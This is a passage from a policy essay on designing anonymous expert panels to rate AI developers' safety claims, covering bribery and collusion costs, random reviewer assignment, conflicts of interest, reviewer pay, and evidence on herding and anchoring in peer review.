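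A buyer will want evidence that the reviewer did as she was told. If the operator publishes the tags, she can prove to the buyer that one of them is hers, so the operator should check tags privately. Even then, she could signal to the buyer by including an odd phrase they had agreed on in her review, and a system that publishes free text can't prevent this.

Using AI to write reviews is harder to police, and some of it is harmless. An expert who finds a flaw and asks a chatbot to tidy up the English has still done the work. One who pastes in a system card and submits the output is presenting the model's judgment as her own. If four of seven reviewers do this with the same model, the panel has closer to four independent opinions than seven, and the model they use may belong to the developer whose claim is under review.

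The operator should make reviewers say which AI model they used and for what, and cap the number of claims each person can rate in a month. Per-claim tags hide how many claims a reviewer has rated, so the reviewer's software would also need to send a monthly tag that can be used, for example, four times. For a random sample of reviews, the operator could send the reviewer follow-up questions through an anonymous text channel, with a short deadline. A good answer would prove little, because the reviewer could get it from a chatbot, but someone who can't explain their own objection probably hasn't read the evidence.

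### What three seats out of seven would cost

Three of seven seats fall short of a majority but can still change the result. Suppose the operator publishes the median, which is the fourth rating when all seven are put in order. If three dishonest reviewers all give the top mark, the median becomes the highest rating from the four honest reviewers.

The table adapts Huang and colleagues' cost formula, which adds the price of the accounts, the price of the actions and any setup cost. All the prices are invented. It assumes that reviewers choose their own claims, so that each account gets a seat; random assignment would raise the costs. The other assumptions are:

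- **Any email address:** an account costs $5 and an AI-written review another $5.
- **University address and probation:** an address costs $300. Each account writes ten probation reviews and one that counts, and each review needs an hour of editing at $50.
- **One credential per person, with a live work sample:** the attacker bribes real experts at $20,000 each. One in four accepts, so it approaches twelve, at $500 each to find and sound out.

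| Admission rule | Calculation | Cost of three seats | Who might expose the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any email address | 3 × ($5 + $5) | $30 | Probably nobody outside the attacker's team |
| University address and probation | 3 × ($300 + 11 × $50) | $2,550 | The university or the people impersonated |
| One credential per person | 3 × $20,000 + 12 × $500 | $66,000 | Nine experts who refused, and three who accepted |

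A large developer could easily afford $66,000, so the risk of exposure is the better deterrent. If each of the nine experts who refused had a 10% chance of reporting the offer, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would report it is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. If half the experts accepted instead of a quarter, the attacker would need to approach only six. The cost would barely change, at $63,000, but the chance of a report would fall to 27%. The operator should therefore set up a safe way to report bribe offers and tell reviewers about it when they join.

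## Assigning reviewers so that colluders cannot pick their targets

The $66,000 estimate assumed that reviewers choose which claims to rate, so every bribed expert gets a seat. Assigning reviewers at random makes the same attack far more expensive. Suppose a developer approaches all 60 experts in a pool at the earlier prices and a quarter of them accept. The developer spends $330,000, but its 15 experts hold a majority on a random panel of five only 9% of the time.

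### Collusion rings at computer science conferences

Large computer science conferences get thousands of papers and recruit many of their authors as reviewers. Each reviewer first bids on papers, marking them "eager", "willing", "not willing" and so on. Software combines the bids with a score for how closely a paper's text matches the reviewer's own work, then looks for the assignment of reviewers to papers with the best total match.

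Members of a collusion ring tell each other which papers are theirs, hide any conflicts of interest, bid high to review one another's work and praise the partners' papers they are assigned. The computer scientist Michael Littman wrote in Communications of the ACM in 2021 that some colluders also temporarily change their display names while reviewers discuss a paper, perhaps to avoid becoming known for supporting weak work. Many conferences cap the number of papers they accept, so a paper that gets in through collusion displaces someone else's. Three conferences held in 2019 found evidence of such rings, according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘plot promotions using conference collusion rings’*.

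Collusion rings used to consist of people who knew each other. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) describes public social media posts in which reviewers ask strangers to trade bids and high scores. In August 2026, AAAI, which runs one of the largest AI conferences, told its members it had received reports and supporting evidence of such pacts (AAAI, 2026).

Safety reviewers would rate developers' claims instead of each other's papers, but they could seek out targets in the same way. A researcher who hopes for a job at a developer could volunteer to review all its claims and rate them favourably. A competitor's shareholder could volunteer for the same claims to rate them poorly, which conference organisers call torpedo reviewing. Experts who have sold their votes would volunteer for whichever claims the buyer chose. These people could all be real, qualified and registered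 only once, so the checks for fake accounts wouldn't stop them.

### How much bidding helps a ring

This is hard to measure well at real conferences, because nobody knows for certain who colluded or can rerun the conference without them. In *CABAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a conference instead, with 100 generated papers and a language model playing each of 140 reviewers based on real researchers' profiles. They ran the conference with honest reviewers, then again with colluders. Of the 92 reviewers who were also authors, either a fifth or a half colluded, in groups of two or three.

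When the ring coordinated its bids, 72–77% of its target papers went to at least one colluding reviewer, compared with 28–30% when the same reviewers bid honestly. Colluders scored these papers about two points higher out of ten than honest reviewers did, which raised each paper's average by roughly 0.9 points. The average over the whole conference rose by only 0.13 to 0.38 points, so an organiser watching the overall scores could easily miss the collusion.

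The two-point gap is weaker evidence than the rise in access, because the prompts told colluders to favour their partners' papers. Some colluders were told to give the highest score an honest expert could plausibly give, and even they gave scores well above those of the honest reviewers.

### Random assignment with a cap

*Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposes capping the chance that any reviewer gets any particular paper. The software still favours good matches, but it chooses at random within the cap. In the paper's simulation, the reviewer who was the eighth-best match for a paper never got it without bidding, but could guarantee it by bidding high on that paper and low on all the others. With a 50% cap, this strategy worked at most half the time.

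The cap also protects anonymity. If the assignment always follows the same known rule, a developer that can reconstruct the inputs can work out who reviewed its claim, whereas with a cap it can only guess.

A small pool limits how low the cap on each reviewer's chance of getting a claim can be. Those chances must add up to the number of seats, so a panel of five needs at least ten eligible people for a 50% cap and at least 50 for a 10% cap. With 15 eligible people, the lowest possible cap is one-third.

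AAAI used a capped random assignment for its 2026 conference, with 22,495 papers and 24,854 reviewers in the first phase. *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software also penalised putting past co-authors or reviewers from the same region on the same paper, and penalised pairs of reviewers who had bid on each other's work. The software finished in under 30 minutes.

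For its next conference, AAAI went further and banned people who bid on each other's papers from reviewing each other. It also discourages mutual reviews that arise without bids and will audit any that remain. Boehmer, Bredereck and Nichterlein (2021), in *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible*, studied the general version of this ban, which also rules out longer loops, such as A reviewing B, B reviewing C and C reviewing A.

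The table compares the measured effects. Match quality is the software's own score for how well the assigned reviewers fit the papers. It doesn't measure how good their reviews were.

| Defence | Where the figures come from | Effect on colluders | Match quality kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% cap | ICLR 2018 conference data, Jecmen and colleagues | At most a 50% chance of getting a chosen paper | 90.8% |
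| Capped random assignment | Simulated conference, Xing and Brian | Success of the strongest attack fell from 67% to 31% | 96.8% |
| Capped random assignment plus penalties | AAAI 2026, first phase, compared with the older method | Mutual-bid pairs fell from 950 to 0, co-author pairs from 1,028 to 158 | 97.2% |
| Ban on mutual review | Simulated conference, Xing and Brian | Simple pairs' success fell from 31% to 26%; the strongest attack barely changed | 100% |

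The ban on mutual review has almost no downside, but it does little to stop collusion. It applies only when two people would review each other's papers at the same conference, so a colluder can still do a favour now and have it returned at the next one. Three colluders can also get round the ban by reviewing in a circle. In safety review, the nearest equivalent would be researchers at two developers going easy on each other's employers. The operator can prevent that more simply by barring developers' current staff from rating.

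Getting rid of bids wouldn't solve the problem, because colluders can exploit the text-matching software without them, as *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* (Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah, 2025) shows. In Xing and Brian's simulation, such manipulation raised the success of a collusive bid from 31% to 86%. An operator should therefore draw panels from the broad fields that issuers have certified and ignore any profile that reviewers write about themselves.

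### Why bids rarely expose a ring

Detecting colluders would be better than only hindering them, but their bids look too much like those of honest specialists. Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, planted artificial rings in two sets of bids, one from a real AI conference and one synthetic, and tried several fraud detectors. When ten colluders bid on all of each other's papers, the group flagged by the best detector overlapped with the planted ring by only 31% on average, measured as the number of people in both groups divided by the number in either. In one dataset, colluders who escaped every detector were assigned to up to 30% of their partners' papers.

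The detectors did better on large, tightly connected rings. Small rings resemble honest groups, because people in a narrow field want to read each other's work. Zhou and colleagues found the same trade-off with 18 colluders among 140 reviewers. One detector caught 16 of them but flagged 89 people. A stricter one flagged about four people, of whom about three were colluders.

A safety operator would have less evidence of collusion, because random panels involve no bids to examine and four biologists who always agree may simply be right. The operator could recheck the reviews because of such a pattern, but should have direct evidence, such as a message offering to trade votes, before expelling anyone.

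### Colluders who can't check on each other

Xing and Brian use a model to explain why pacts between strangers are fragile. Suppose Kim and Lee agree to inflate each other's scores, and Kim is assigned Lee's paper. Praising it takes effort, risks punishment, and does nothing for Kim's own paper, which depends on what Lee does. Lee is in the same position. Each should expect the other to break the pact, so if they never met again, it shouldn't form.

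It can survive because conferences recur every few months, authors see the reviews of their own papers, and recruitment groups remember who broke a promise. In the model, cooperation lasts only if

δ ≥ (s + e)/b + c/(ρb)

Here δ is how much the next round matters compared with this one, including the chance that the partnership continues. The benefit of one inflated review is b, the expected punishment for writing one is s, the effort is e, and the loss from using up a bid is c. The chance that a bid leads to an assignment is ρ.

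For example, let b = 100, s = 10, e = 20 and c = 5. If bids succeed half the time (ρ = 0.5), δ must be at least 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. If random assignment cuts ρ to 0.1, δ must be at least 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, so fewer pacts survive. If a chatbot writes the review and e falls to zero, the threshold at ρ = 0.5 drops to 0.2, which makes collusion easier to sustain.

Random assignment also makes it harder for partners to monitor each other. When Lee doesn't get Kim's paper, Kim can't tell whether Lee bid and lost or never bid. Kim can threaten to end the pact after several misses in a row, but that sometimes punishes a loyal partner. At the 67% success rate of the strongest attack, a loyal partner misses three times in a row only 3.5% of the time, but at a 31% success rate, this rises to 33%. At the lower rate, Kim would have to tolerate seven misses to keep the risk of dropping a loyal partner below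 one in ten, but in the model, tolerating more than five lets Lee profit by never bidding. No rule satisfies both conditions, so strangers can't police the pact.

Xing and Brian advise conferences to publish the cap, since it works partly by making colluders doubt each other. No venue releases the data they needed, so they simulated a conference with 6,000 papers and 9,000 reviewers, and had to guess at values such as the punishment for colluding and the benefit from it. A two-person pact raised a paper's chance of acceptance from 25.0% to 28.2%. None of their detectors scored above 0.322 on F1, a measure that is 1 when a detector flags every colluder and nobody else.

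Someone buying votes on a safety panel would have a similar problem, because a bribed expert could get a seat, rate honestly, and say that the draw had passed her over. The buyer could pay only when the claim scores well, which needs no monitoring but sometimes means paying for other people's honest ratings. Friends who already trust each other are harder to deter, as are rivals who act alone and so don't depend on anyone's promise.

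### How often colluders capture a random panel

Suppose 6 of 60 reviewers collude and the operator draws five at random. There are 5,461,512 possible panels, and 3,162,510 of them contain no colluder. At least one colluder therefore sits on the panel 42% of the time. To count the panels with a colluding majority, multiply the ways to choose the colluders by the ways to fill the other seats:

- Three colluders: 20 × 1,431 = 28,620 panels
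- Four colluders: 15 × 54 = 810 panels
- Five colluders: 6 panels

That makes 29,436 panels, or 0.54%. If reviewers could choose their claims, the six could take all five seats every time.

The figures are much worse if only 15 people are qualified to judge the claim. Which row of the table applies depends on how many of the six colluders are among those 15. About two would be there by chance, but a developer buying votes on a biological weapons claim would buy them from biologists, so all six could be among the 15.

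| Eligible reviewers | Colluders among them | At least one on the panel | At least two | A majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 42% | 7.4% | 0.54% |
| 15 | 2 | 57% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 15 | 6 | 96% | 71% | 29% |

Even two colluders can raise the panel's median to the highest honest rating by giving top marks. Expanding the panel to seven seats lowers the chance of a colluding majority from 0.54% to 0.10% in the large pool, but only from 29% to 23% in the small one. For narrow claims, the operator should enlarge the pool of qualified reviewers before adding seats, and publish the number of eligible reviewers next to the rating.

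These figures assume that everyone invited accepts. Colluders always will, but honest experts may be too busy. If half the 54 honest reviewers decline, the operator is in effect drawing from 27 honest reviewers and six colluders, and the chance of a colluding majority rises from 0.54% to 3.1%.

To limit selective acceptance, reviewers should sign up before they know what they will rate:

1. The operator announces a numbered claim and its broad field, but not the developer or the wording.
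2. Available reviewers submit their per-claim tags, which stop anyone from signing up twice.
3. The operator draws eight tags in random order, with an outside witness watching.
4. The eight learn who the developer is and either prove that they have no conflict or withdraw. The first five without a conflict form the panel.

Reviewers who often withdraw without a conflict should lose their place in the pool for a while. The operator must also keep the panel secret until the ratings are in, because a buyer who knows the five names needs to bribe only those people. The ICLR 2026 leak led to attempts to bribe reviewers.

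### Conflicts of interest in a small field

Many of the people who understand AI safety claims have worked for a developer, taken its money or held its shares. Excluding all of them can make the panel easier to capture, because colluders can hide their ties. Suppose 45 of the 54 honest reviewers in the pool of 60 have some tie to the developer and withdraw, while the six colluders hide theirs. That leaves nine honest reviewers and six colluders, and the chance that colluders form a majority of the panel rises from 0.54% to 29%.

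The rule should therefore depend on how much the reviewer could still gain or lose. The two-year limit below is a judgement call. The same rules should apply to ties with the developer's direct competitors, whose shareholders could profit if the developer gets a bad rating.

| Tie | Rule | What the issuer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Current job, paid contract, shares or grant | May not rate the claim | Contracts and grant records; for shares, mostly a signed declaration |
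| Job or grant that ended within two years, or free model access | At most one such reviewer on a panel | Employer's letter, grant records, declaration |
| Older tie | May rate; counts in the published panel total | Employment history |

Ties between reviewers matter too, because two people from the same laboratory may share opinions even if neither is dishonest. In a 2020 study, Jecmen and colleagues divided conference reviewers into groups of 15 and assigned at most one reviewer from each group to a paper. Match quality fell no further than it had with the 50% cap alone. A registrar that knows the reviewers' names can enforce such limits.

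An anonymous reviewer can still prove that she has no listed conflict. When she registers, the issuer checks her employers, funders and declared shareholdings, gives each organisation a public code and signs the sorted list of codes inside her credential. Her software then proves to the operator that the developer's code isn't on that list, without revealing anything else about her past. It uses the same method to prove that her credential isn't on the list of cancelled ones.

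Such a proof is only as good as the list. The issuer may know nothing about:

- shares that she bought last week or that her husband owns
- a job offer that she is negotiating
- a friendship, a grudge or a former partner at the company
- a strong prior belief that the company is reckless, or that it is saving the world

Before joining a panel, a reviewer should prove that she has no tie to the developer and sign a statement that nothing has changed since the issuer's last check. If she lies, nobody can punish her by name unless someone else exposes her. If only 15 of 60 people have no tie to the developer, the proof also cuts her anonymity set to 15, well below the suggested minimum of 50. A former employee who needs full anonymity can't give this proof for her old employer, so she should send the operator a checkable objection instead of a rating.

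### Who pays the auditor: a trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on reviewers' pay comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to submit yearly reports from auditors they chose and paid, much as AI developers choose their contracted evaluators today. Auditors often charged less than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests that some skipped them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with 473 plants. They left the system unchanged for about half the plants and made four changes for the rest:

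- They assigned the auditors at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid auditors 35,000, 40,000 or 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeats.

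Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as meeting the legal limit. For particulates, an air pollutant, 73% of auditors' readings were just under the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. The changes made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come merely from hiring more honest people. The plants also polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to get accurate reports.

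The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show which one mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforced each other. Without rechecks, a plant could offset higher pay with a bribe, and if plants still chose their auditors, the ones known for leniency would keep winning business. They also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors.

### Paying safety reviewers

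An operator can copy the first two changes almost directly. Each developer would pay a fixed, non-refundable fee into a common pool before the draw, and reviewers would get the same amount whatever rating they gave. The fee has to cover careful work. If a review takes 16 hours and an expert's time costs $100 an hour, each review costs $1,600 and a panel of five costs $8,000. Having another expert redo one of the five reviews brings the total to $9,600. A $20,000 bribe would outweigh even a generous fee, so the operator still needs random panels and rechecks.

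Rechecks are harder to apply to AI safety claims, because nobody can measure whether a model "could not cause severe harm" the way engineers can measure the same chimney again. A second expert can rerun a test, redo the arithmetic or confirm that a cited document supports a statement, but can only offer another opinion on the broader judgements. A bonus for agreeing with that opinion would reward reviewers for guessing what others think. The operator should pay accuracy bonuses only for statements that someone can settle, including some that it already knows to be true or false.

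Bonuses can also reveal who wrote a review. If the operator pays reviewers by name and only one review earned a bonus in March, whoever received the bonus wrote that review. The operator could use two or three pay levels, as in Gujarat, and have each reviewer's software claim a single total every six months. The software would use the same kind of proof that lets psychology students collect course credit without revealing which studies they joined.

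## Collecting ratings before reviewers see one another's

Even honest reviewers drawn at random can make the same mistakes if they see one another's ratings too early. A reviewer who changes her rating after reading her colleagues' reviews may have learned something, for example that the tested model lacked a tool that the developer's staff use. She may instead be herding, which means copying their scores without knowing the reasons for them. If she hardly changes her rating despite strong new evidence, she may be anchoring, which means adjusting too little from her first score. The operator should let reviewers learn from one another while giving them as little chance as possible to copy scores.

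### How two early ratings can settle the outcome

Suppose seven reviewers judge a claim one after another, and each sees the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them. The claim is unsound, but the reviewers start with no leaning either way. Each reads the evidence correctly 70% of the time and trusts their own reading in a tie.

1. The first reviewer misreads the evidence and says "sound".
2. The second also misreads it and says "sound".
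3. The third correctly reads the claim as unsound. But two verdicts, each as likely to be right as hers, point the other way, so she says "sound".
4. The fourth knows that the third would have said "sound" whatever she had read, so her verdict tells him nothing. He is in the position she was in and also says "sound", as do the remaining three.

The panel endorses a false claim by seven to nil, although five members may have read the evidence correctly. Economists call this an information cascade. The first two reviewers both misread the evidence in 9% of cases (0.3 × 0.3), and if they disagree, the next two can start a cascade in the same way. Overall, the majority is wrong about 17% of the time, compared with 13% if all seven judge separately. With 21 reviewers, the majority would be wrong less than 3% of the time if they judged separately, but still about 16% of the time if they gave their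 verdicts in turn, because reviewers who join a cascade add no information.

Everyone in this example reasons sensibly, but people also copy answers they can see are wrong. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated a classic experiment in which five actors give a wrong answer about the length of a line before the real participant answers. Among 210 people, the error rate was 33%, and it fell to 25% when correct answers were paid.

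### Experiments on copying and anchoring

The largest experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months on a news site similar to Reddit, according to MIT News. The researchers randomly raised or lowered comments' starting scores. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik and colleagues, 2013) reports that a raised score made later users 32% more likely to vote positively and increased final scores by 25% on average. Lowered scores had no such lasting effect, because some users voted those comments back up while others voted them down further, and the two reactions cancelled out (Taylor, 2013, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*). If safety reviewers behaved similarly, a developer could gain by arranging for a friendly reviewer to go first. But voting on a comment takes far less thought than judging a system card, and a comment's merit is partly a matter of taste.

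In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) paid 144 students in Zurich for accurate estimates of known quantities, such as the number of murders registered in Switzerland in 2006 (198). The students worked in groups of 12 and answered each question five times. Between rounds they saw the group's average, everyone's estimates or nothing. When students saw other people's estimates, their own moved closer together and they grew more confident, but the group's error didn't fall significantly. The slight fall that did occur was partly luck, because typical estimates were too low and the average that students saw, which was usually much too high, pulled them up.

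Averaging works because errors in opposite directions cancel, but they may no longer cancel once people's estimates converge. If the true value is 50 and two people guess 30 and 70, each is wrong by 20 but their average is exactly right. If they talk and both settle on 60, each has halved their error, but the average is now wrong by 10. But influence doesn't always do harm. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of influence depends on how centralised it is and how the first estimates are spread.

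The clearest evidence that experts also move towards scores alone comes from an experiment on reviews of medical research proposals. According to Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from 'peers'*, 47.1% of reviewers changed their rating after seeing other reviewers' scores. Reviewers in a control group could also amend their ratings but saw no other scores, and none did. The other reviewers were fictitious, as Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) note in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, so their scores contained no information about the proposals. However, it's reasonable to give some weight to what looks like a colleague's opinion.

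Two trials with researchers in computer science and related fields found no effect. At ICML 2020, reviewers wrote their own reviews before discussing a paper. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, chose 1,544 papers that looked borderline. For 755 of them, they asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion, and for the other 789, the most negative. The openers' initial scores averaged 4.03 and 2.76 out of 6, so the two sets of discussions started differently. The conference accepted 21% of the first group and 25% of the second, a difference that could be due to chance. If reviewers followed the first speaker, the first group should have had the higher acceptance rate. Given the margin of error, a positive opener could have raised the acceptance rate by at most about one percentage point.

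This trial tested the effect of speaking first. It couldn't test whether reviewers copy scores, because everyone in both groups could see the other reviews, and the scores for each paper moved closer together by about the same amount in both groups. Reviewers may also have resisted the first speaker because, unlike the people in the cascade example, they had already written down their own opinions.

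Liu and colleagues tested for anchoring by asking 108 researchers to review a made-up paper. Half saw its main result as an animated graph, and the rest saw the animation frozen on its first frame, which showed a much weaker result. After the second group had given their scores, the experimenter blamed a technical fault, had them reload the page, which showed the full animation, and invited them to revise. Their average overall score rose from 5.52 to 5.91 out of 10, close to the first group's 6.04. Their average score for the quality of the paper's evidence ended slightly above the first group's (2.39 against 2.35 out of 4).

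Liu and colleagues found no sign of anchoring, though their sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. The 13 least confident reviewers in the revising group ended about half a point below their counterparts, but 13 people are too few to support a conclusion. Changing a score was also easy in this study because the frozen graph was nobody's fault, whereas a safety reviewer may have to admit that she misread a system card.

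### Why converging scores don't prove herding

ICLR, another large AI conference, publishes its reviews, so researchers can track how scores change. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) compared scores before and after authors replied to their reviewers in 2024 and 2025. Disagreement between reviewers of the same paper fell by 9–10%, although 81% of scores in 2024 and 75% in 2025 never changed. For papers that the conference chose for talks, disagreement fell by 41% in 2024 and 48% in 2025.

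Several processes could produce this pattern. Suppose three reviewers give a paper 3, 6 and 6. The authors show that the first reviewer misread a table, and she raises her score to 6. The record would look the same if she had given in to the other two, or if the official in charge of the paper had asked for a consensus. Kargaran and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations without a control group of reviewers who never saw the other reviews. The large fall for talks may also come partly from selection, because a paper is more likely to earn a talk if its harshest reviewer has raised their score.

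Comparing two independent panels provides a better test. If discussion helps reviewers find the right answer, it should bring panels that discuss the same paper separately closer together. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a 2000 study of medical care reviews in which discussion increased agreement within pairs of reviewers but not between pairs.

NeurIPS ran a much larger test in 2021, giving 882 papers to two committees that didn't know about each other. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The committees reached opposite decisions on 23.0% of the papers, compared with 35.1% if they had accepted the same share at random. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the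 other rejected 50.6%. A smaller trial in 2014 found disagreement on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. Some authors in 2021 put more effort into answering the committee that already liked their paper, which may have limited agreement between the committees.

Other results from the 2021 trial are more worrying for safety review. The two committees disagreed on 24 papers even though each was unanimous. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethical concerns and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Many of the split decisions were about borderline papers, but in some cases one committee had found a serious fault, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. A second panel might therefore find a problem with a safety claim even if the first found none.

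### What ICLR's ratings show about noise

In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (November 2026), Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker estimated how much of a rating depends on which reviewer a paper happens to get. They modelled each rating as the paper's quality, meaning whatever its reviewers would agree on, plus a random error. They fitted this model to first-round ratings from 2023 to 2027, then simulated a conference that accepts the top 32% of papers by average rating.

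| | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed | 4,833 | 40,458 |
| Correlation between two underlying readings of one paper | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Accepted papers that are in the top 32% by quality | 67.5% | 58.5% |
| Accepted papers that fresh reviewers would accept again | 56.4% | 47.0% |
| Papers in the top tenth by quality that are rejected | 13% | 25% |

Every row except the first is a model estimate. Accepting papers at random would reproduce 32% of the accepted list in a rerun, so the process still does better than chance. The 2027 ratings come from early in the discussion period, and nobody knows how much that affects the figures.

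Reviewers of the same paper disagreed slightly less in 2025 than in 2023, so careless reviewing doesn't seem to explain the decline, at least up to 2025. But the papers' quality estimates had moved closer together, so ordinary disagreement mattered more. A safety operator could have the same problem if most of the claims it reviews are of similar, middling quality.

*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) found no robust trend at ICLR between 2017 and 2025. It used final scores, in which Arbuzov and colleagues also find no trend. Huang points out that fitting models to final scores makes reviewers look more consistent than they are, because it counts convergence during discussion as agreement about quality.

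The sharpest drop came between 2026 and 2027, when the share of accepted papers that belonged in the top 32% fell by 5.4 percentage points. Noisier ratings account for only 0.7 points of this. The average number of reviews per paper fell from 3.9 to 3.1, which accounts for 2.5 to 3.1 points, and the rating scale shrank from six levels to four, which accounts for 1.6 to 2.2. The ranges depend on which change one counts first. With about three reviews per paper on a four-level scale, 21% of the simulated papers had an average rating exactly at the cut-off.

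Reviewers of safety claims should be able to mark a point halfway between two of the five steps on the rating form. This keeps the form's plain wording and preserves detail that could not be recovered if reviewers had to round to a whole step.

Arbuzov and colleagues also simulated a discussion in which reviewers learn nothing new about the paper. For each first-round rating, they drew a final rating at random from real reviews that had started with the same score and were about as far from the other reviewers' average. The simulated reviewers therefore changed their scores as often as real ones.

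In the 2024 simulation, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.17 to 0.27, and in 2025 it rose from 0.15 to 0.26. But selection got worse, with the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% falling from 62.8% to 59.6% in 2024 and from 61.3% to 57.7% in 2025. Reviewers who rate a paper lower than their colleagues do are the most likely to raise their scores, whether or not the low rating was right. In the simulation, about a third of the papers that gained a place this way belonged on the list, compared with half of those they displaced.

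The simulation shows that an operator can't take rising agreement as evidence of better ratings. It doesn't show that discussion made ICLR's choices worse, because real discussions contain information and the actual correlation rose further, to 0.33 in both years.

### How many reviewers a panel needs

The correlation between individual reviews determines how much to trust a panel's average. Suppose ratings across claims have a total variance of 1, of which a share *r* comes from something all reviewers of a claim would pick up and the remaining 1 − *r* is individual error. Two reviews of the same claim then have a correlation of *r*.

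Averaging *n* reviews leaves the shared part unchanged and, if the errors are independent, divides their variance by *n*. The variance of the average is therefore *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*. Its reliability is the fraction of that variance that is shared, which is also the correlation between the averages of two separate panels of *n* people:

r / (r + (1 − r)/n) = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The table uses ICLR's correlation of 0.19 and the earlier estimate of $1,600 per careful review.

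| Reviewers | Calculation | Reliability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 / 1 | 0.19 | $1,600 |
| 3 | 0.57 / 1.38 | 0.41 | $4,800 |
| 7 | 1.33 / 2.14 | 0.62 | $11,200 |
| 20 | 3.80 / 4.61 | 0.82 | $32,000 |

Arbuzov and colleagues get 0.42 for two panels of three because they don't round *r* first. Going from three reviewers to seven improves reliability about as much as going from seven to 20. A large developer could easily pay for 20 reviews, but 20 people would be half of a pool of 40 biological weapons experts.

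Nobody has measured *r* for AI safety claims, and it probably varies with the wording. ICLR asks reviewers for an overall judgement of a paper, and they should agree more about a narrow statement about test scores. If careful wording raised *r* to 0.5, three reviewers would reach a reliability of 0.75, which is higher than seven reviewers would reach with an *r* of 0.19.

The formula fails when reviewers share a bias, because it treats everything they have in common as accurate. Suppose that 0.10 of the shared 0.19 reflects the truth and 0.09 reflects misplaced trust in the same flawed test. The average ratings of two panels of 20 would still have a correlation of 0.82, but only 43% of the variation in those averages would reflect the truth, and adding reviewers could not raise that above 53%. One expert who knew what was wrong with the test might help more than another 20 reviewers who trusted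 it.

Copying also makes the formula misleading. At ICLR 2025, the correlation between recorded ratings was 0.15 before discussion and 0.33 after it. With those figures, the formula implies that discussion raised the reliability of a three-person panel from 0.35 to 0.60. But NeurIPS compared two real committees and found almost no gain. The operator should therefore estimate *r* from ratings that reviewers gave before they saw anyone else's.

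### A two-round procedure

No experiment described here tested the full procedure below, but each step addresses a problem that one of them identified.

1. Each reviewer works alone and submits the complete rating form, including objections, before a deadline. Until everyone has submitted, the operator shows reviewers no ratings, averages or comments.
2. The operator circulates the objections, test results and sources in random order, without scores, overall verdicts or names (the UAI trial suggests that known senior reviewers carry extra weight). The developer may reply to the objections.
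3. Everyone rates the claim again. Reviewers who change an answer must name the evidence that persuaded them or the mistake they had made. Those who keep it must say why the most serious objection didn't change their mind, which should discourage anchoring.
4. The operator publishes each reviewer's two ratings side by side, with the reasons.

Reviewers may worry that the operator will alter their first ratings. To make any change detectable, each reviewer's software can publish a hash, a short code calculated from the rating and a long random number. The code doesn't reveal the rating, but once the reviewer discloses the rating and the number, anyone can recalculate the code and check that the rating is the original one.

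Suppose seven reviewers rate the statement that a model lacks stealth in real use, on a scale where 5 means very strong support. Only reviewer A has noticed that the developer's staff use a version of the model with a memory, and that the developer never tested this version.

| Reviewer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rating | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
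| Second rating | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Five reviewers lower their ratings and cite A's objection. If the operator had collected only first ratings, A's discovery would have appeared only as one low score among seven. Publishing both rounds also lets readers see that the new median depends on a single fact. If the developer later proves that the tested version had the same memory, readers will know which five ratings to reconsider.

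The second round is cheap, adding $1,400 for seven reviewers if each spends two hours at $100 an hour. Hiding the scores works only partly, because a reviewer who lists six serious faults has obviously given a low rating, and friends on a panel can compare scores privately. Reviewers may also have read a public verdict from METR or a well-known critic before they start, so they should state on the form which outside assessments they have seen.

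Some reviewers will change their rating without naming any evidence or mistake. The operator should ask them once for a reason and, if they don't give one, count their first rating.

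## Scoring reviewers by their track record, and what prediction markets add

An operator with seven independent ratings still has to decide how much weight to give each one. To give more weight to reviewers who were right before, it needs a fair score and enough claims with known outcomes to calculate it, and the claims are harder to find than the score.

### A score that rewards honest probabilities

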